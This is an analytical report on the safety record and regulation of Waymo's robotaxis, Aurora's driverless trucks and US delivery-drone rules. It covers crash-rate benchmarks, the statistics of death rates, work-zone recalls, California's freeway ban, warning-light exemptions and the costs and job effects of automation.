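Waymo said in December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's rough calculation, made after the January events, suggests that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. According to Education Week (2026), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters every week. If so, the known violations are a tiny fraction of all encounters. But most buses have no camera to record other violations, and neither Waymo nor Koopman has published a comparable rate for human drivers.

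Koopman also argues that a person who committed dozens of these offences would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo kept operating. The comparison is harsh, because Waymo's fleet drives as far in a week as an average American does in about 300 years. But he is right that the penalties were slight. EcoloAuto reports a fine of $300 per citation, so 20 citations would come to $6,000. One of his readers objected that driverless cars might be worth having despite rare lapses if they prevent many deaths overall. That supports letting Waymo operate, but it is a poor reason for letting its cars drive near school buses before it had fixed the fault.

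In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to determine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents the agency knows of happened after Waymo said every car had the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is also meant to establish what caused the later incidents. The January case shows that the cause may not be the software.

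Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where cameras on the buses should catch most violations. But the period includes the summer holidays, and an offence leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it. Waymo's cars record what they do, so NHTSA could get a more reliable answer by asking Waymo for the data from every encounter with a school bus since the update.

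## Waymo's crash record and its faults across the fleet

The school-bus violations and the San Francisco power cut exposed particular faults in Waymo's cars, but only crash rates can show whether the cars injure people more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo is the only American developer that publishes enough mileage data for anyone to calculate those rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

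| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three could occur by chance even if the true average were as high as about nine, but that would still be some 85 percent below the human figure.

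The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48 percent, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over being hit from behind.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

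Waymo calculates its benchmark for human drivers from police-recorded crashes and the miles people drove in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most because crowded districts have more crashes. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national average would be misleading.

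The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, each has crashed once in 100 miles, although there was only one crash in 200 miles of driving. Waymo's collisions are usually with somebody outside the fleet, so counting crashed vehicles gives the fair comparison. Counting crashes instead would lower the national human rate from 3.3 to 1.9 per million miles and make human drivers look much safer than they are.

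The last step corrects for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo therefore divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark by 47 percent. The 32 percent is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Even without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

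### Peer-reviewed studies and independent checks

Waymo's researchers have published this method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their 2024 paper, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo says a later paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. The figures for 271.3 million miles come from a company page, which applies the same method to newer data. Outsiders can check much of the arithmetic, because Waymo lets them download the data and match each crash to its federal report.

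Working with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using insurance claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results as 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. These were liability claims, so they come closer to showing who was at fault, which Waymo's own comparison does not account for.

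The most independent analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which had not yet completed peer review, adjusts for unreported human crashes by removing company reports of bumps that an ordinary driver would not have reported, instead of raising the human total. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 percent of the crashes met that test, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

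On that basis, Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68 percent lower than the human rate. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods treat unreported crashes so differently. The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in all police-reportable crashes at 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, though the sample was small.

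Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS's figure includes crashes that only damaged property, which explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains more of it, because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including the suburbs, without giving extra weight to the crowded districts. The institute also had to take Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions on trust.

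According to those descriptions, other drivers were mostly at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo that could plausibly share the blame for hitting a person or vehicle ahead of it; that Waymo hit a person in Santa Monica.

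### What the comparison leaves out

The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that the average driver is the status quo its cars change, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. This is a good reason for a regulator to use the benchmark when deciding whether to allow the service. The benchmark is less useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an experienced taxi driver, and Waymo says no comparable public data exist for such drivers.

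Waymo's cars also travel empty between fares, which could lower their injury count because there are no occupants to injure. The company points out that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag point is the stronger reply because the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected in an earlier dispute that Waymo had driven only about 0.004 percent of the distance Americans drive in a year. This objection hardly matters for injury crashes, but it is much stronger for deaths. The total distance Waymo has driven matters far more than its share of national driving, just as a poll's accuracy depends far more on how many people answer it than on the size of the country. Human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes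 over the distance Waymo has now driven.

Waymo's safety comparison also omits crashes that its cars may help to cause without any contact. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison would not count this crash even if it covered freeways, because nothing touched the Waymo.

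Waymo excludes such cases because police figures for human drivers exclude them too. This probably favours Waymo, since Understanding AI found that most of the possible mistakes by Waymo's cars involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Cruise's taxi, by contrast, had moved when it should have stayed still. Crash data also omit harm without a collision, such as delays to ambulances.

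### Why crash counts mislead without mileage

Since 2014, California has required companies testing automated vehicles to report crashes, however small the damage. NHTSA introduced a national rule in 2021, the Standing General Order, which at first covered almost any physical contact. One company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the thresholds closer to those for human drivers, who in many states need not report damage below about $1,000. No federal rule requires companies to report their mileage.

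A high crash count in these reports can therefore be weak evidence that a company's cars are unsafe. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) found that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. Waymo's share is high mostly because it runs many more cars than its competitors. Without the competitors' mileage, nobody can tell whether their cars crash more or less often per mile than Waymo's.

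In Los Angeles, Waymo's crashes tripled in a year while its crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. If crashes triple while mileage quadruples, for example, the rate drops by a quarter. Crashes also vary in severity. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or objects, the collision changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. The new reporting thresholds can also reduce the number of reports without making any car safer.

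### The death rate

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to study them. If a fleet's deaths happen independently at a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so a fleet with no deaths must drive about 3/*r* miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is below *r*. For a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance is about 250 million miles.

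The human death rate has fallen recently, so a driverless fleet needs more miles to show that its own rate is lower. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and a projected 1.10 for 2025. It estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, although rates tend to be lower early in the year. At a human rate of 1.10, a fleet with no deaths would need about 273 million miles. Waymo was just short of that in June and was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

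People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in the reports for 2021 to 2024. Humanoid Liability, an unofficial tracker, lists one death, in a San Francisco collision in January 2025, but its count stops in August 2025. Waymo's own data include deaths in a "serious injury or worse" category, which held about three crashes up to June 2026, so no more than about three of the crashes it counted can have been fatal. Each death sharply increases the required mileage.

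| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 270 million |
| 1 | About 430 million |
| 2 | About 570 million |
| 3 | About 700 million |

One death in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.37 per 100 million, a third of the national rate. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, but about 20 percent of the time they would have one or none by chance. The evidence therefore does not yet show that Waymo's death rate is lower, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test this. Its cars should reach 430 million miles around the spring of 2027. If the total were still one death at that point, the chance of human drivers doing as well by luck would be about 5 percent.

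Even then, the comparison would be rough. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, and it divides total deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. A death in a crash involving a Waymo counts fully against Waymo, whoever caused it. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, 2026). If the pedestrian had died, a simple count would have added a death to Waymo's record.

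For now, the fall in serious injuries is better evidence. A fleet with 95 percent fewer serious crashes has probably prevented some deaths as well. This inference is weakest for rare faults that could kill in ways ordinary crashes do not.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, just after dropping off a passenger outside the school. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, and hit her about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. These facts are preliminary and come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

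Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

In a statement included in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company claimed that a human driver would have reacted later and hit her at about 14 mph, bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США* reports. In its safety research, Waymo compares its cars with a modelled driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard.

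The comparison shows the value of a fast reaction, but it seems to assume that the human would also have approached at 17 mph. A careful driver might have been going slower. NHTSA is investigating whether the car took enough care, given the school, the other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less before impact, which cut the square of its speed by at least 253 (17² − 6²). Stopping from 15 mph would have required a cut of only 225 (15²). So if it had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet, which takes less than two seconds, and braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. A person who braked as late as the modelled driver would have cut the square of their speed by only 93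 (17² − 14²), and could have been sure of stopping only from just under 10 mph.

Waymo's car probably did better than an attentive person would have at the same speed, but it is much less clear whether it did better than a cautious parent, who might have driven past the queue very slowly. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

### One fault, many cars

Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a scene such as a badly marked road closure, others are likely to misread it too. Among a hundred human drivers, only a few may make that mistake.

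In May 2026 Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It recalled more than 3,000 cars over the fault. By then, similar problems had begun on freeways, where Waymo had started carrying passengers only the previous November.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
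|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six events, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway work zones |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | Three cars entered an active work zone |

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. After the May events it stopped freeway service again, and in June it decided to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of a work zone. The school-bus fault had also involved misplaced priorities.

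Elliot Slade, a passenger caught in a work zone in May, told CBS News that the car sped up with police in the distance and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

The new software gave work zones higher priority and slowed a car that might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a work zone, so the repair needed more human work as well as better code. Waymo updated all 3,871 cars between 16 and 29 June, much faster than anyone could retrain that many drivers. Public freeway rides returned in Phoenix in late July, but the problem recurred within four months.

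Shared faults also weaken the crash statistics. The usual confidence calculations treat crashes as independent, but the seven cars in the Bay Area made the same mistake on the same day. If a repair crew had been working just past the cones, the fleet's record could have worsened within minutes. Waymo also combines every software release in its averages, which gives it enough data for a comparison, but a dangerous new release could go unnoticed for months.

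### California's freeway ban

On 6 November 2026, the day after the Burlingame incident, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared. A Waymo tried to pass them and stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and made the order public six days later. The DMV found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered work zones where people were present. Rules adopted in April gave the DMV more scope to restrict part of a company's service, so it could let Waymo's taxis keep running on ordinary streets.

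The order has no end date. To get it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond properly to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company replied that the incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The ban was still in force on 19 November.

### How both findings can be right

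*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that Waymo has cited its safety record in earlier disputes. That record does not contradict the DMV's restriction, which applies only to freeways. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful result. Even on the same roads, a fleet with a low average crash rate can still be seriously dangerous in one uncommon situation.

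The lack of injuries so far is weak reassurance. The table above lists 16 known entries into work zones. Even if these had been independent trials, 16 without an injury would be consistent with an injury risk of up to 17 percent per entry. Because the entries came in clusters, they are weaker evidence than 16 independent trials would be. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when freeway service began, the Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann noted that collisions at higher speeds are more severe.

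Until Waymo publishes its freeway crash rates, the ban is a proportionate response, because it covers only freeways and followed two failed rounds of fixes. Those rates could support a reasonable argument against it. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and if Waymo's cars were safer on freeways overall, moving their passengers into ordinary cars could cause more injuries than the ban prevented.

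Waymo is continuing to test on freeways, but with a safety driver in each car.

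## Aurora's driverless trucks and the driver's other duties

While California was barring Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, Aurora was expanding a driverless freight service that runs mainly on interstate highways in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Its trucks encounter fewer pedestrians and junctions than a city taxi does, but a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and needs a long distance to stop. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect the truck, check the load, talk to police and set out warning triangles after a breakdown, so a company that removes the driver has to get each of these jobs done another way.

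### The observer's return and the size of the fleet

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without drivers in spring 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora attributed the request to prototype parts in the trucks and said its software did not require observers.

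Aurora avoided the problem by switching to another maker's trucks. It bought tractors from International, had the engineering firm Roush Industries fit them with Aurora's system, and put them into service without observers in July 2026. Paccar's chief executive said the same month that his company still did not plan to take drivers out of its automated trucks. Volvo plans to start driverless operations with its own trucks in early 2027.

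Published figures for Aurora's fleet differ because they cover different sets of trucks. In April 2026, Aurora told the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US trucking regulator, that it had 109 heavy trucks. In October it had around 20 self-driving trucks in on-road operations, according to *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks* (Hayek, 2026). The larger figure probably includes trucks that still carry a person.

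Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that in late October the company had built just over 20 more trucks and expected to reach 20 a week in early December. Four weeks at that rate would add 80, so Aurora would need roughly another 80 from November to reach 200. Supply delays and quality checks had slowed assembly just before then, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). The 2026 target looks difficult, and the 2030 target would then require a fleet 150 times larger within four years.

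Aurora's safety record is clean but short. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*, from the investment site Rallies, reports over 250,000 driverless miles without an incident as of early 2026. Trucks with twice the injury-crash rate of human drivers in Waymo's cities would still have about a 15 percent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. The chance would be higher on freeways, where crashes are rarer. Aurora's trucks also had observers aboard for much of the 250,000 miles.

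### Who does the rest of the driver's job

| Duty | Ordinary truck | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck before a trip | Driver | Trained staff at the terminal |
| Checking that the load is secure | Driver, before and during the trip | Shipper or terminal staff, before the trip only |
| Getting past an unusual road closure | Driver, with advice from a dispatcher | Software, with advice from a remote assistant |
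| Dealing with police | Driver | Software pulls over; company staff talk to the officer by telephone |
| Warning traffic about a stopped truck | Driver places triangles | Lights on the cab flash |
| Handling a breakdown | Driver, or a mechanic the driver calls | Software stops the truck; a mechanic travels to it |

Most of these jobs move to another person. Inspection moves most easily, because a technician at a terminal can check brakes and tyres at least as well as a tired driver can. Cargo checks are harder to reassign because federal rules require drivers to repeat them on the road, within the first 50 miles and then at least every 150 miles or three hours, unless they are hauling a sealed trailer they may not open. A driverless truck can carry a sealed trailer of groceries without anyone making those checks, but a machine chained to an open trailer may work loose on the way. One of Aurora's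 customers, Value Truck, hauls oversized industrial equipment as well as retail goods and perishables, and the equipment will probably be the last of these loads to travel without a driver.

Which company is responsible for this work depends on the contract. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial report, describes two arrangements. In one, Aurora holds the operating licence, controls the truck and pays for insurance. In the other, a haulier buys and manages the trucks and subscribes to Aurora's driving system. Aurora plans to start moving customers to subscriptions in 2027, so hauliers would then have to arrange inspections and load checks for trucks whose software they do not control.

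Aurora's remote assistants, based in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh, take over the part of the driver's job that requires judgement about the road. Interiano compares them to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. They must have at least five years' driving history and may not use personal devices at their desks. They work 12-hour shifts, four days one week and three the next. Federal rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours' driving in a shift, but that limit does not apply to people who advise trucks from an office. But assistants can leave their desks for breaks, and a truck alerts them when it needs help, so the work demands less constant attention than Vasquez's job in Tempe did.

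Pulling off the freeway when no assistant answers is a sensible fallback, but it can leave a heavy truck standing beside fast traffic with nobody in it. If a network failure stopped several trucks at once, as the power cut stopped Waymo's taxis, safety would depend on how well other drivers could see the trucks.

### The warning triangles

American rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway to set out warning devices within ten minutes. On an ordinary two-way road, the driver places one about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side and one about 100 feet away in each direction. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver places one further back, up to 500 feet away, so approaching drivers see it before the truck. A driver approaching at 65 mph gets about five seconds' notice from 500 feet.

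A driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was then also interested in trucks, asked FMCSA to let them use flashing amber lights mounted high on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024 because the proposal lacked "necessary monitoring controls to ensure highway safety", according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). Aurora sued. In October 2025, under a new administration, FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver, which the agency then renewed, and Aurora dropped the case.

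In April 2026 Aurora applied for a five-year exemption. By law, FMCSA had to decide whether the lights would probably be at least as safe as the triangles. Aurora argued that triangles blow away or fall over, and that placing them puts a person on the shoulder or in a traffic lane. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) summarises Aurora's evidence. During the first waiver, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used the lights for nearly 10 hours in total, with no malfunctions and no collisions while stopped. Aurora also submitted two studies from 2022, its own and one that Waymo sponsored.

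Ten hours of use provides some evidence that the lights switch on reliably but almost none about whether they prevent crashes, because a stopped truck would very probably go ten hours without being hit, whatever warning it gave.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small truckers, objected that the research did not cover the full range of curves, hills, weather and equipment failures. It also asked what the lights would do for a truck lying on its side. FMCSA replied that triangles also fail when drivers misplace them or are too badly hurt to place them, and that it had no data suggesting the lights would fail more often.

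That answer deals with broken lights better than with bends in the road. Even a working light on the cab cannot warn anyone who cannot yet see the cab, while a triangle 500 feet back can. On a straight road, though, the lights may well be better, because they start flashing long before a driver could walk back with a triangle, and nobody has to step into the road. The largest police union, whose members often work beside stopped vehicles, backed the change. The Fraternal Order of Police (2026) wrote that the lights improve a stopped truck's visibility for all road users.

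FMCSA granted the exemption on 7 October 2026. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) lists the main conditions: the lights must come on within five minutes, and companies must report crashes within five days and performance every year. Any company with level 4 trucks can use the exemption if it notifies the agency first. Kodiak, a competitor, has carried more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with an observer aboard and plans to start hauling for IKEA without one.

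Kostas Giannoulias, a cargo-van driver, had meanwhile challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court on the ground that he shares Texas roads with Aurora's trucks. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the waivers. He asked it to reconsider the same day, citing internal documents that he said came from an Aurora employee. Aurora asked the court to seal the documents.

FMCSA could make the exemption conditional on companies reporting where each truck stopped and how close other vehicles came. It could then compare stops near bends with stops on straight roads. With crash reports alone, FMCSA will need years to assess OOIDA's objection, because crashes into stopped trucks are rare.

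### What decides the saving

A human driver costs roughly $1.00 a mile, according to Rallies. The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research group, found almost the same figure for 2024 in its annual cost survey, with about 80 cents in wages and 20 cents in benefits. Together, these made up 44 percent of the $2.26 a mile it cost to run a truck.

Removing the driver does not save the driver's full cost, because other people now do part of the work. Aurora's shift pattern averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one assistant's desk day and night takes four people. Aurora has not disclosed how many trucks each assistant covers, so the table below gives the cost of remote and terminal staff per mile for several possible numbers. It assumes that staff cost $50 an hour with benefits, each trip needs two hours of inspection, fuelling and trailer work at terminals, and a truck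 covers 250,000 miles a year, which is Aurora's goal.

| Trucks per assistant on duty | 240-mile trips | 500-mile trips | 1,000-mile trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.17 | $1.95 | $1.85 |
| 5 | $0.77 | $0.55 | $0.45 |
| 10 | $0.59 | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| 40 | $0.46 | $0.24 | $0.14 |

With one assistant for each truck, the staff would cost about twice as much as a driver. Assigning ten trucks to each assistant removes most of that cost, and going from ten to forty saves only another 13 cents a mile. After that, trip length affects the cost more. Dallas to Houston is about 240 miles, and on a trip that short the terminal work alone costs 42 cents a mile.

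Aurora would also take part of the difference, because it aims to charge subscribers at least 85 cents a mile. At 85 cents, if the price includes remote assistance and the haulier pays for terminal work, the total comes to $1.27 a mile on the 240-mile route, $1.05 on a 500-mile route and 95 cents on a 1,000-mile route. Only the 1,000-mile route costs less than the $1 a mile for a driver, by 5 cents.

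Hauliers might still want the trucks because they don't have to stop for a driver to sleep. Suppose a truck costs $40,000 a year to finance. If one driver takes it 100,000 miles in that year, financing comes to 40 cents a mile. At 250,000 miles it falls to 16 cents, although the truck will also wear out sooner. Aurora makes this case with the 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix. VnExpress' *Aurora mở rộng tuyến xe tải tự hành đến Texas* reports the company's comparison, in which a human driver completes three trips a week, an automated truck completes eight, and the profit margin rises from 3 percent to 10 percent. At the same price per trip, weekly profit would rise from about $185 to $1,640, with most of the gain coming from the five extra trips.

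Eight trips a week would total more than 400,000 miles a year, far above Aurora's goal, so the comparison describes a very good week. The truck also needs freight to carry at every hour, and it needs weather it can drive in. Aurora (2026) says that bad weather limited its driverless operations in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025, and that its newer software can handle rain, fog and heavy wind.

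For now these savings are projections. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million.

### Jobs lost and created

If Aurora had 30,000 trucks by 2030, each covering 250,000 miles a year, they would do the driving of about 75,000 people who each drive 100,000 miles a year. With ten trucks per assistant and 500-mile trips, the assumptions above imply about 12,000 remote assistants and 15,000 terminal workers. The net loss would be around 48,000 jobs, before counting mechanics and engineers. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers.

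The consultancy McKinsey projects that 13 percent of heavy trucks on American roads will be self-driving by 2035, TribLive reports. The share of drivers affected could be larger. If automated trucks drove two and a half times as far as the others, 13 percent of the trucks would cover 27 percent of the miles.

Researchers disagree mainly about how far the technology will spread and what displaced drivers will do. Mohan and Vaishnav (2022), in *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States*, assumed that software would drive the highway part of each trip and people the local parts. They estimated that automation could affect up to 94 percent of long-haul drivers' hours if it worked in all weather, but only about 10 percent if it stayed in the southern states. They also concluded that extra local driving was unlikely to make up for the lost long-haul work. By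 contrast, a 2021 study for the US Department of Transportation modelled the whole economy, in which cheaper freight creates work elsewhere, and projected a net gain of about 26,000 to 35,000 jobs. It projected layoffs only if adoption was fast, because so many long-haul drivers leave the job every year.

Both findings can be right, since a new warehouse job in Ohio does not help a 55-year-old driver in Texas. Aurora says its trucks will free Value Truck's drivers to concentrate on local freight. Many drivers would prefer local work because it gets them home at night, but Mohan and Vaishnav's result suggests there will not be enough of it for everyone if automation spreads widely.

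Driverless trucks have had little observed effect on employment so far. Twenty trucks do the work of perhaps 50 drivers, too few to show up in national figures. Taxis offer a better early test. Waymo's cars were driving four million miles a week in February 2026, which at an average of 15 mph is the work of about 6,700 full-time drivers. Some of those rides replaced trips by private car, bus or foot, so fewer taxi drivers than that lost work, and nobody has established how many.

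### Laws requiring a person on board

The Teamsters, a large American union, wants states to require a trained human operator in heavy automated trucks. In 2025 it backed Nevada's SB 395, which covered commercial vehicles over 26,000 pounds. Hayek reports that the bill passed the state Senate but failed in the Assembly. California's legislature passed similar bills in 2023 and 2024, but the governor vetoed both. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would stop states from imposing such a requirement. The Department of Transportation says it wants to move towards a single national standard.

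The union's case is about both jobs and safety. Peter Finn, a Teamsters leader, called the technology "dangerous and inferior" and said the Nevada bill was critical to protecting the middle class. On safety, an operator could recheck a load, place a warning triangle before a bend and talk to police. An operator would also notice a collision that the sensors missed, as a driver in Cruise's taxi would have. Paccar, an experienced truck maker, also asked for somebody in the cab while the equipment was new.

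However, the Tempe crash showed how little protection an inattentive operator provides. An operator would also be at risk in any crash the truck had. Requiring an operator would remove nearly all the economic reason for automation, since the haulier would pay for both a driver and the software. If the legal limits on driving hours applied to the operator, the truck would also have to stop while that person rested, or carry two operators.

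A permanent requirement is therefore hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because most of the operator's useful work happens at terminals or after the truck has stopped. A state could instead require companies to get someone to a stopped truck within, say, an hour, which would cost much less on a busy route. A temporary requirement is easier to justify. Aurora's 250,000 miles are too few to show that its trucks are as safe as human drivers, and observers cost little in total while the fleet is small. Lawmakers could tie the end of the requirement to a published crash record over a set number of miles, but that would not protect the jobs the Teamsters want to keep.

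## Delivery drones and the proposed US rule for flight out of sight

The United States already has a rule for small drones much like the one the Teamsters want for trucks. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, in force since 2016, covers commercial drones under 55 pounds. Each flight needs a pilot with an FAA certificate, who may fly only one drone at a time and must keep it close enough to see.

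The FAA can waive some of these limits, but National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes waivers for flight out of sight as few, complex to obtain and restrictive. Such rules make it much easier to use a drone to inspect a roof or photograph a building site than to run a delivery service. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, that would make flight out of sight routine and would not require a certificated pilot.

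### How the delivery companies got permission

Part 107 does not let the FAA waive the sight rule for drones that carry other people's goods for payment, so delivery companies instead sought air carrier certificates under Part 135, the rules for charter flights and air taxis. Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, obtained one in 2019, followed by Amazon in 2020 and Zipline in 2022. The companies also needed exemptions from requirements written for aircraft with people on board. The FAA attaches conditions to these exemptions, including how many drones one pilot may oversee, so staffing ratios differ between companies and can change whenever the FAA amends an exemption.

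At first, companies flying drones out of the pilot's sight generally had to post observers on the ground to look for other aircraft. With an observer every two miles, a ten-mile route would need about five observers for a flight of roughly ten minutes. Removing the observers could therefore save more labour than giving each pilot several drones.

From 2023 the FAA let the companies fly without observers once they had shown another way to avoid collisions. Zipline fitted its drones with microphones that listen for aircraft. Amazon flew its drone near aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon while FAA inspectors watched, and got permission in May 2024.

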